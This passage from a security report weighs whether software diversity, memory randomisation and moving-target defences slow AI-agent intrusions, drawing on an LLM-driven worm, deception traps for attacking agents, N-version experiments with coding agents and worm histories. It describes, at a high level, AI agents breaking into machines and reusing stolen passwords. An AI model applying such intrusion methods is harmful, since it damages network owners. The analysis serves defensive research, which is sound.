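*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses such costs to explain why most careless internet users come to no harm. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog might occasionally get into their bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Language models make this kind of research cheaper. Carlini and colleagues had them search half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of the energy company Enron for secrets such as passwords. The search cost roughly $60 to $100, less than a dollar per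 employee, and found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that the cost of tailoring an attacker's actions after a break-in will fall similarly.

Guan and colleagues' worm runs its language model on the machines it has taken over, so the attacker pays nothing extra for each new infection. But *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that no attack is free, since setting it up and turning access into money both cost something. Banks can reverse most transfers, for instance, so a stolen password is worth much less than the balance of the account. Vulnerable machines can also go unattacked for a long time. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 internet-connected industrial devices. Researchers had warned about such devices for nearly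 a decade and their number kept growing, but the predicted large-scale attacks had not arrived. Cheap agents remove one obstacle to these attacks, but perhaps not the main one.

### Attempts and detection

Cost limits how many attempts an attacker can make, and detection can end them sooner. The following formula, which is original to this report and not a published finding, illustrates how the two interact.

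On each attempt, an agent succeeds with probability q, and the defender notices the attempt with probability d, independently. The defender removes the agent after noticing a failed attempt. If the defender notices only the attempt that succeeds, it is too late. Let P be the chance that the agent succeeds at or before the first detection. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability q. With probability (1 − q)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed and is back where it started, with chance P again. So P = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)P, which gives

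P = q/(q + d − qd)

| Success chance per attempt | No detection | d = 0.05 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| q = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The value 0.44 is the share of attempts in which Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control of a machine, while 0.10 and the detection rates are examples. A network with q = 0.44 and d = 0.05 almost never stops the agent, while one with q = 0.10 and d = 0.20 stops it nearly two times in three.

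If the defender notices no attempts, the agent eventually gets in at either success rate, and diversity only delays it by raising the average number of attempts from about two to ten. If the defender notices 5% of attempts, the same fall in the success rate q lowers the agent's chance of getting in by 25 percentage points, and if the defender notices 20%, by 44 points. Diversity therefore protects most when defenders notice failed attempts and act on them. When q and the detection rate d are both small, the agent's chance of getting in, P, is roughly q/(q + d), so halving the agent's success rate helps about as much as doubling the detection rate.

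Lohn's estimate is more optimistic for the defender, partly because he calculates the chance that an agent stays hidden through the average number of failures before a success. With q = 0.10 and d = 0.20, that average is nine failures, and the chance of staying hidden through all nine is 13%. The formula above gives 36% because it counts the agents that succeed on the first or second attempt, with little risk of detection.

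The difference grows when an attacker must get through several defences. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face fifteen defences. Each defence takes an average of twenty attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. Including lucky attackers, who need fewer attempts than average, raises it to about 99%, and the defender then needs 22 defences to bring it back below 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since seven more defences are a small addition for stopping 100,000 attackers. But the defences have to fail independently, and fifteen products with a common flaw may provide very few separate layers of protection.

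### When attempts are not independent

The formula uses one success rate for every target, which can mislead. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. For any single problem or request, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula would predict. The average over the whole collection usually fell much more slowly, because a few cases had a tiny chance of success on each attempt and kept failing through many attempts.

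In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, the model Opus attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It succeeded all eight times on six tasks and never on eight others. No single success rate across all tasks can explain both results. A rate of about 84% would account for the six perfect scores, but would make eight failures on even one task extremely unlikely.

Attack success is also somewhat uneven across machines. When Guan and colleagues calculated success separately for each machine and then averaged, they got 52% to 55%, not 44%, because difficult machines had accumulated many failed attempts. An agent could also average 44% by succeeding 88% of the time on half the machines and never on the other half. With 5% detection, it would then take over about 50% of the machines, rather than the 94% expected if its success rate were 44% on every machine. Diversity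 therefore limits an agent's reach far more when it puts some machines beyond the agent's abilities than when it makes every machine slightly harder to attack.

Failed attempts on one machine can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because an agent can learn from them. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) models an attacker whose chance of success is 1 − e^(−α(ρ+1)), where ρ is the number of earlier probes and α sets how much each one helps. With α = 0.1, the chance is about 10% on the first attempt and 39% on the fifth. If the defender notices 20% of attempts, this attacker gets in 56% of the time, compared with 34% for one that never improves. In the model, the defender can reinstall the machine from a clean copy, which wipes out the attacker's progress but costs money and may interrupt work. Reinstalling after every attempt would lower the attacker's success rate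 from 56% back to 34%.

Compromising one machine can also make the next one easier to compromise. The copies of Guan and colleagues' worm passed on the passwords they found, so machines with different software could be compromised one after another. Detection in one office can also help defenders elsewhere, if the alert leads other offices to change their passwords. Lohn leaves this benefit out of his model, which makes his result more cautious in that respect.

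The detection rate, d, is the least certain number in the calculation. Guan and colleagues put no antivirus or other detection software on their network, so their trial gives no value for it. Diversity may also change d, because defenders have to recognise attacks on every system they run. The AI defender in *ARENA* missed most of an intrusion when the log format changed. If varied software cut the agent's success rate from 0.44 to 0.10 but also cut detection from 0.05 to 0.01, the agent would still get in 92% of the time, compared with 94% before.

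## Experiments with varied software and moving targets

The calculation with three diverse servers assumed that they failed independently. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer, relies on the same assumption.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

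Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight versions failed at once on two of those tests. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 tests with shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworked the figures.

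Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does once a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same ones. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

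Diversity still helped, though far less than the theory predicted. A single version failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. The published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on about one if the versions had failed independently.

The gap may be wider for security, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds an input that defeats two of three versions can send it as often as they like. But these numbers cannot be used to estimate the rate of shared security flaws, because a wrong answer about a radar echo does not give anyone access to a computer.

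### The critics, and a repeat with coding agents

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and they dismissed the programs as small classroom exercises. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which only two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical.

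Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. They added that the group's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had found dependent failures in 20 other programs.

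Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, because the critics had not measured it. But the critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a narrow basis for judging the whole method, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result might not extend to other programs.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. American aviation rules, for example, allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

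Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against an expected 115. Many had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

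Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the benefit was uneven. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, because two of their three members usually shared the main mistake. Those trios were barely more reliable than one typical faulty program.

This result suggests that asking several AI models for the same program may not be an easy way to get diverse software. The natural diversity among rival vendors' products may also be smaller than it looks if the vendors write them with such models. However, the experiment covers only one small program, and most of the failures came from a couple of hard passages in the specification.

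### Randomised memory layouts

Artificial diversity does not rely on independent authors. Its most widespread form is address space layout randomisation. By the account in Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight's *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, it appeared in Linux in 2000 and in Windows in 2007. (The third author is the Knight of the 1986 experiment.)

A running program keeps its instructions, the library code it uses and its data in memory, where every item has a numbered address. Some coding errors let an attacker's input overwrite the stored address of the instruction the program will run next. To exploit such an error, the attacker usually has to supply the address of something useful.

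With randomisation, the operating system shifts the main blocks of memory by a random distance when the program starts. The program adjusts its own references and runs normally, but the address the attacker uses is usually wrong, so the attack crashes the program.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long an attacker needs to guess the random distance by which a program's memory has been shifted, in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They gave a randomised web server a flaw modelled on a real one and attacked it over a network. The server ran on a 32-bit processor, the standard type at the time, which left only 16 random bits for the position they needed, or 65,536 possibilities. Finding the right one would take about 32,768 guesses on average. The attack took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

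An obvious remedy is to reshuffle the memory after every guess, but it helps surprisingly little. Suppose the secret has n random bits. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the expected number of guesses is

(2ⁿ + 1)/2

If the layout changes after every guess, each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding, and the attacker needs 2ⁿ guesses on average. Reshuffling therefore only about doubles the work, however often the defender does it. A wrong guess rules out just one position in 65,536, so the attacker loses very little when a reshuffle makes that information useless.

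Detecting the guesses would help defenders much more, since nearly every wrong one crashes part of the server. By the earlier formula for attempts and detection, if the memory layout is different for each guess, an attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being cut off after each wrong guess would get in only about 1.5% of the time. Shacham and colleagues doubted that defenders could manage this. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in under four minutes, and shutting the server down automatically would let the attacker cause an outage. Blocking the sender fails if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers. Automated defences may respond faster today, but defenders still have to choose between an outage and a possible break-in.

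A larger secret protects better. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit processors to have at least 40 random bits available, or about 17 million times as many positions. At their attack's speed of roughly 150 guesses a second, the average search would take more than a century.

A larger secret helps only if the attacker has to guess it. In the system tested, everything in a block of memory moved by the same distance, so one leaked address revealed all the others in that block. A forty-bit secret would then protect no better than a sixteen-bit one. Evans and colleagues describe flaws that leak such addresses. They also describe attacks on web browsers that often succeeded at the first attempt because they made a large share of all guesses work.

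Another weakness was incomplete coverage, since an attacker could use the parts of a program that were not moved. Among the operating systems that Evans and colleagues reviewed, Apple's left the main program code in its usual place, while Windows 7 and Ubuntu moved it only for some programs.

### Compiler-made variants and parallel copies

A compiler can randomize a program more finely than by moving whole blocks. It can add random gaps, as Forrest's did, or change the order of functions in a library. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a random order of functions would add 10 to 12 bits of randomness. At the speed of their attack, a search that took less than four minutes would then take between two and a half and ten days. An attacker who learns one address also learns less about the others when the distances between items differ from copy to copy.

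However, a compiled layout stays fixed until someone recompiles the program. Anyone who can read one copy of a shared library knows its layout on every machine that uses the same copy, and rebuilding all of a system's libraries takes a long time. If a vendor randomised its program once and shipped the result to all hundred accounting offices, they would still be a monoculture, because every office would have the same new layout.

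Another technique scrambles a program's instructions with a random key that differs for each copy. Each copy unscrambles its code as it runs, so code that an intruder adds without the key turns into nonsense. This does not protect against an attacker who only reuses code that is already there.

All these methods depend on a secret, but running variants side by side can remove the need for one. In the N-variant systems that Evans and colleagues describe, a monitor sends every input to two copies of a server. One copy uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0, and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. Both copies give the same answer to ordinary requests. An attack that relies on a particular address can work in at most one copy, so the two behave differently and the monitor can raise an alarm.

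The attacker gains nothing from learning the layouts, because no address is valid in both copies. This is a firmer guarantee than N-version programming offers, because the copies are built to differ in the property the attack depends on, whereas Knight and Leveson's versions differed only in whatever ways their programmers happened to write them differently. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the program's logic, which both copies share. Both copies must also process every request, and harmless differences in timing can look like an attack, especially in programs that do several things at once.

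### When movement helps

Designers of a moving-target defence have to decide what to change, how to choose its new state and when to change it. Evans and colleagues examined the ways an attacker can get past a randomised program, and asked in each case whether repeatedly changing the secret would help.

| What the attacker does | Benefit of changing the secret repeatedly |
|---|---|
| Uses a weakness that does not depend on the secret | None |
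| Gets the program to apply the secret to the attacker's own input | None |
| Guesses the secret, or makes many guesses work at once | At most doubles the expected time |
| Learns the secret from one probe, then attacks | Large only if the change comes between the two, often within a fraction of a second |
| Works out the secret piece by piece | Potentially large |

They modelled the last case mathematically. A secret of four bytes, each with 256 possible values, has about 4.3 billion combinations, but an attacker who can confirm one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes. If the secret changes partway through, the attacker has to start again from the first byte. The figures below follow from the model's assumptions.

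| Secret changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Probes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | About 700 |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | 250,000 |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | 2.1 million |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | 20 million |
| 4 probes | 0.000006% | 40 billion |

An attacker sending 150 probes a second would need about five seconds against a fixed secret and less than half an hour against one that changed after every hundred probes. Evans and colleagues considered such slow changes ineffective. They report that a system with scrambled instructions could change its key every tenth of a second with an average slowdown of 14%. The same attacker could send only about fifteen probes between changes and would need more than eight days.

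So movement helps most when an attacker must collect and combine many pieces of information. An AI agent does much of this on a network, where it maps machines, tries logins and builds a plan over many steps. But changing addresses or memory layouts will not stop an agent that finds a reused administrator password, a case that belongs in the table's first row.

In Anderson and Mitchell's models in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, some combinations of defence settings make the protected system less secure. For instance, an intruder who already controls one machine might benefit if the defence moves a valuable service onto it.

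### Moving a network

Much recent work moves parts of the network and leaves the programs unchanged. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) built a small company network with a web server, an application server and a database, and changed the paths between them every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The attacker had to break into the web server, move to the application server and copy data from the database.

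Copying the data took about 2.5 seconds on the static network and between 12.7 and 14.8 seconds when paths changed every 10 seconds. The researchers report that the whole attack succeeded 4% to 20% of the time at the 10-second interval and 54% to 73% at 30 seconds. These rates match the researchers' formula exactly and appear to be calculated rather than counted from repeated attacks.

The formula uses the share of each interval that remains after the attacker has scanned the network and prepared an attack. If that work takes 8 seconds, the information stays valid for the remaining 20% of a 10-second interval. An attacker who has to do this twice succeeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With a 30-second interval, the same calculation gives 54%.

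By this formula, success depends on the attacker's speed. An attacker who needed only 2 seconds would succeed 64% of the time even at the shortest interval, while one who needed a minute would never succeed. Current language-model agents can be slow, as Guan and colleagues' worm was, so rapid movement might delay them more than it does a scripted attack. However, the formula assumes that a new path makes everything the attacker learned useless. The servers in this network kept their flaws, so the path may not matter to an agent that can still reach them.

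The evidence on overhead is stronger, because the researchers measured it. At the 10-second interval, the network controller's processor load rose from 7.6% to 14.9%, and its memory use from 21% to 37%. Delay between the web and application servers rose from 1.9 to 4.7 milliseconds. The connection to the database got faster, apparently because the new rules gave traffic a more direct route. No service went down. Farhad and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that replaced whole virtual machines and interrupted service for about 11 seconds each time.

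Moving target defences can disrupt some of the services they protect. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) rejects changes at fixed intervals for car chargers because each change would interrupt charging sessions in progress, as the attack itself would. Its own defence makes changes only in response to an event, which avoids the regular interruptions but makes the protection depend on detecting the attack.

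Address changes also need spare addresses. *LLM* (2026), whose title refers to an older kind of neural network and not to large language models, describes a test network with 8 machines that can move among 256 addresses. The defence predicts where an attacker will scan next and moves machines out of the way. When the attacker's scans followed a pattern, this reduced successful scans more than random movement did. Against random scans, it did about as well as an existing method. An agent could therefore remove much of the defence's advantage by scanning unpredictably.

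### Attackers that learn

Few published tests set a moving target against an attacker that learns, and tests against language-model agents are especially scarce. *ROAM* (2026) tests a power-grid defence trained by trial and error against an attacker trained the same way, which chooses where to insert false data after seeing the defender's latest move. This attacker exposed weaknesses, dependent on the grid's layout, that fixed attack scenarios had not revealed. On test hardware with 19 grid sensors, a reshuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average and left the defender blind for 2.6% of each decision cycle.

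The closest evidence on language-model agents is indirect. When Lukáš and colleagues reassigned a network's addresses between training and testing, these agents usually still attacked in a sensible order but could get stuck in loops or invalid actions.

Researchers have done more with deception, which gives an attacker false information instead of making true information expire. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a web application's source code and plant fake pages and passwords around the application. The defense redirected anyone who used these, or who attacked a spot the model had marked as risky, to an isolated copy of the application from then on. The researchers told the attacking agents to distrust convenient shortcuts, but not whether there was a trap.

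| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With planted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX, an open-source attack system, used a DeepSeek model in these tests. In about half of its runs against the two versions of the defence tested, its attack succeeded on the isolated copy and left the real application intact. The defence diverted these attacks without weakening them. Because the copy was identical to the original, software diversity played no part in this protection.

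The result for Opus is the weakest evidence of the three, because the researchers had developed the defence on those tasks with that model. The new tasks are a fairer test, although ARTEX attacked each only once per defence. ARTEX had no successes with a defence in place on the 30 tasks where it had succeeded without one and had a valid defended run, but this is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

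Defenses that deceive attackers but leave the real vulnerability reachable have had mixed results. Roh and colleagues cite one system that cut the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%, and another with no reported real break-ins on 15 tasks.

Telling hacking agents to look out for honeypots, which are decoy systems, appears to do little harm to their ability to attack real targets. *Honeyval* (2026) tested four agents on real applications with and without this instruction. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 55% to 69%, while Gemini 3 Flash's slipped from 60% to 59%, and there was no clear trend across the four agents.

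Roh and colleagues' defence also has a more practical weakness. In their tests, each attacker had its own connection, so the router could always identify which traffic to send to the copy. On the open internet, an agent that came back under a new identity would start again at the real application.

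## Shared flaws, worms and outages in deployed systems

Deployed systems have whatever variety their owners happened to buy, whereas the experiments described so far tested variants that researchers had deliberately written, randomised or moved. There is no agreed way to measure variety in deployed systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, reports that there is no threshold at which an organisation's computers count as a monoculture, and that people mostly rely on knowing one when they see it. It simulated a Chinese state-sponsored attack on two US government agencies, one more uniform than the other, and then asked NIST to define monoculture and explain how to measure the risk.

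Two kinds of record give a partial answer: databases that list which products share a published flaw, and the histories of worms and outages.

### Flaws that operating systems share

In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues used NIST's National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that server operating systems share. They chose 11 systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD families. After discarding vague or disputed entries, they had 2,270 flaws from 1994 to 2011. They read every description and noted which part of the system each flaw was in.

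They then compared all 55 pairs of systems. A full server had all the applications that came with the operating system. An isolated server had none of them, was kept in a locked room and accepted no remote logins, so only flaws exploitable over the network counted.

| Pair | Shared flaws, full servers | Shared flaws, isolated servers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 13 |
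| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 6 |
| FreeBSD and Windows 2000 | 4 | 4 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems from the same family share many more flaws than those from different families because they reuse each other's code. The database listed 334 flaws for Windows 2008, and 84% of them were also in Windows 2003. Moving from full to isolated servers removed 76% of the shared flaws on average. For isolated servers, the paper's table shows 18 pairs of systems with no flaws in common and 31 with at most one, although its text gives the first number as 21. Only seven flaws affected four or more of the isolated systems. The most widely shared flaw affected six systems. It was in the code that handles internet connections and let an attacker disrupt service.

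These results are encouraging for an organisation that wants four different servers to vote on each answer, but some of the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Of the 18 pairs with no shared flaws, 14 include either OpenSolaris, with only six eligible flaws in the database, or Ubuntu, with only ten. Systems with few recorded flaws will rarely share one. All six OpenSolaris flaws were also in Solaris, the system it came from.

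Garcia and colleagues were surprised by how few flaws the Linux systems shared, and suggested that this was because each distributor customises its software. They also note that the count may be low because their method misses any flaw filed under a component, such as the Linux kernel, instead of an operating system. If that happened often, the true overlap is larger. Less popular software also gets less attention from people who look for flaws, so an unusual system may have more undiscovered flaws.

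They treated every shared flaw as if one exploit would work on all the systems that had it, though they acknowledged that an attacker might have to write a separate exploit for each. Diversity may therefore protect against a fixed exploit better than their counts suggest. An agent that can rewrite an exploit for a second system would remove much of that extra protection.

*OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, warns that the database records flaws but not how often attackers used them to break in. A low overlap also doesn't mean that either system is hard to attack. Debian and Windows 2008 had no flaws in common, but as isolated servers they had 28 and 56 of their own. Overlap determines how many systems an attacker can break into with a single flaw. The strong hypothesis depends on whether an agent can find a second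 flaw for the second system, which is a separate question.

### The same component in different products

Computers that run different operating systems can still share flaws in other software. In December 2021 the developers of Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a record of events, disclosed a flaw that could let an outsider take control of a machine. Vendors had built Log4j into many products that otherwise had little in common. A company could run one such product on Windows and another on Linux, buy them from competing firms, and still have the same flaw in both. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, so they had to find it before they could fix the flaw.

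Garcia and colleagues' count of flaws for isolated servers would not have revealed this problem, because it leaves out applications. They recognised that a real server must run at least one application, but expected it to add few flaws compared with the operating system. However, a single flaw, such as the one in Log4j, is enough to expose every server if they all have it.

They found a milder case themselves. A flaw they attribute to BIND, a popular program for looking up internet addresses, appeared in the records of three Linux systems and two versions of Windows. They concluded that running the same server program everywhere was unwise, even on different operating systems. They also cite an analysis of 2,356 American security notices from 2000 to 2010, in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That is about four flaws a month in products that a buyer might have thought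 were independent alternatives.

The evidence favours diversity more for some other products. A study of bug reports for four database programs, which Garcia and colleagues also cite, found that only a few bugs affected more than one program and none made more than two fail together. The vendor's name is therefore a poor guide to how much real variety a second vendor adds, which has to be checked for each product.

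### Three worms

Worms are close to a natural experiment because they try the same attack on every machine they find, and the machines differ in ways the worms' creators did not choose. Three worms attacked populations of machines of very different sizes.

| Worm | Main target | Machines affected | Time from patch to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | Microsoft's SQL Server and a related database program | At least 75,000 | About six months |
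| Witty, March 2004 | Firewalls from Internet Security Systems | About 12,000 | One day |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows 7 | More than 200,000 | About two months |

Slammer spread faster than any worm seen before it. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) worked out its speed from the traffic that reached unused internet addresses. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, a 2001 worm. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It was not programmed to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many network operators blocked the traffic within an hour, but almost every vulnerable machine had been infected long before then.

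A small market share gave little protection because each infected machine tried about 4,000 random addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one attempt in 57,000 could succeed, so by a rough calculation an infected machine found a new victim every 14 seconds. Even if administrators had cleaned up each machine after an hour, it would have infected about 250 others at the early rate, far above the epidemic threshold of one. A rarer product lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, but more frequent attempts can offset this.

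Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could take less than an hour to infect a population of machines running rare software, even one with fewer than 20,000 machines. People had regarded populations that small as fairly safe from worms, because a random attempt would hardly ever find one of the machines.

The Witty worm proved them right fourteen months later. Shannon and Moore estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004) that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, and that the worm had infected most of them after 45 minutes. It then gradually destroyed data on their disks, and half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting within twelve hours. The worm appeared the day after the vendor announced the flaw and released a patch. Its victims were also more careful than most users, since the flaw was in the firewall they had installed to protect themselves.

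The worm infected nearly all the vulnerable machines, but it did miss some. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed how it picked random addresses and found that its author had made a mistake. The worm could never generate about 10% of all addresses, so roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped because of lucky addresses, not because their software was different. Kumar and colleagues also found that the worm had first targeted machines on a US military base. A small market may not attract criminals seeking profit, but an attacker with a particular victim in mind does not need a large one, which is one reason this market's size did not protect it.

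Witty infected 12,000 machines, less than a sixth as many as Slammer, and computers with other firewalls were immune to it. Software diversity therefore limited the total damage, but running a rare firewall did not protect the owners of the infected machines.

### WannaCry and the value of a patch

WannaCry, a worm that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom, hit the National Health Service in England particularly hard. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that the worm infected 34 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, along with 595 family doctors' practices. By one estimate, the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

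More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, which is close to an operating-system monoculture. Yet the worm infected only about 14% of trusts. Every infected organisation had Windows machines that either lacked Microsoft's March patch or were too old to receive it. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. It also said properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even without the patch. The case fits Ranum's point about local differences, because machines with the same operating system had very different chances of infection.

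Windows XP appears to have contributed little to the WannaCry outbreak, although many news reports blamed it. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran XP, which Microsoft no longer patched for ordinary customers. But Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* reports that the security company Kaspersky saw fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently researchers testing the worm. XP had the flaw, but WannaCry's exploit did not work reliably on it and sometimes crashed the machine instead.

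XP and the patched copies of Windows 7 therefore mostly escaped, but for different reasons. The patch had removed the flaw, while XP still had it and was safe only because the worm's author had not written a version that worked there. Kaspersky's research director thought Microsoft feared that somebody would write one, and Microsoft took the unusual step of issuing a repair for XP on the day of the outbreak. An agent that found an XP machine could try to adapt the exploit on the spot, but it would need a different weakness to attack a patched machine.

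Kaspersky found that 98.4% of WannaCry attacks were on Windows 7, which ran on about 53% of Windows PCs. However, the company counted attacks its software blocked on customers' machines, not all infections. Ars Technica reported that another firm, BitSight, put Windows 7 at 67% of infections. Both figures exceed Windows 7's market share, but they differ too much for either to give a reliable estimate of how much extra risk came with the most popular version.

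### Causes that the records cannot separate

Even accurate counts would leave the cause uncertain. Users of the most common system may suffer more because attackers tend to target it, because it has worse flaws, or because success on one machine leads to success on the next. Only the last is the effect of uniformity that Geer described. If half the world moved to another system, attackers might follow, and nobody can tell from WannaCry how many machines they would have reached.

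Of the 34 NHS trusts infected by the WannaCry worm, 29 were in the North or in the Midlands and East. NHS England attributed this to timing. Trusts in those regions were hit earlier in the day, before a researcher activated a switch that evening that stopped the worm from locking machines. The regional difference therefore may not mean that security was weaker there, since trusts infected later might have had the same flaw and lost nothing.

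Trusts infected by WannaCry tended to employ more staff than average, and some trusts said mergers had left them with many versions of Windows that were hard to keep up to date. This could be evidence that variety makes a network harder to defend, as Schneier argued. But WannaCry spread through Windows file sharing, so it could also spread to more machines in a large trust with a big Windows network. The report does not separate these explanations.

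A further 46 trusts were disrupted but did not report an infection. Some had shut down their systems as a precaution, and others lost access to records or test results that they shared with an infected trust. Running different software would not have helped a hospital whose laboratory results were on another trust's locked computers. Counts of infected machines leave out this kind of shared failure, and counts of disrupted organisations do not separate it from the effects of shared flaws.

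The evidence is also skewed because researchers reconstruct worms that spread widely. A worm that infected a dozen machines and then stopped spreading because too few others ran the same program probably left no record. Such failures would be the best evidence that diversity works, so their absence makes diversity look less effective than it is. Records of AI-driven intrusions have the same gap.

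### An outage without an attacker

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped far more machines than any of the three worms had. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is more than forty times the National Audit Office's figure for WannaCry.

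Such a small share caused so much trouble because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services, as Microsoft pointed out. A market share averaged over all computers can hide this concentration. For example, a program that runs on only 1% of a country's computers could still run on every airport check-in desk, which would make it a monoculture for air travel.

A worm has to find its victims and pass from one to the next, whereas the vendor delivers a bad update directly to all of them. Dividing a network into segments or alternating different programs across it can stop a worm, but a bad update still reaches every machine with that product. Having a second product on some of the machines does help, because the update doesn't go to those machines.

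Repairs were slow. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the fix as starting each machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows for repairs, and deleting the faulty file. United Airlines was still warning of delays the next day, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that the effects continued into the following week. One technician spending ten minutes on each of a thousand machines would need about 21 eight-hour days. If only half of the machines ran CrowdStrike, the repairs would take half as long and the other machines would keep running.

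Microsoft called for vendors and customers to pay more attention to safe deployment. A common method is to update a few machines first and the rest only after those have run without trouble. The machines then run different versions for a few hours or days, so a bad update stops only the first group. However, the machines that wait also keep any flaw the update repairs. A delay of a few hours would have made little difference against Slammer, Witty or WannaCry, but a delay of a week would have left every user of the firewall that Witty attacked exposed. If AI shortens the time between a repair and the first attack on the flaw, defenders will have less time to stagger their updates.

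### Sameness from AI models

AI can make software more alike even when no vendor reuses another's code. If two rival firms use the same language model to write their password checks, both products may contain the same mistake. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found that the coding agents they tested often repeated each other's mistakes. They did not look for security flaws, so their results cannot show how many real products share a weakness for this reason.

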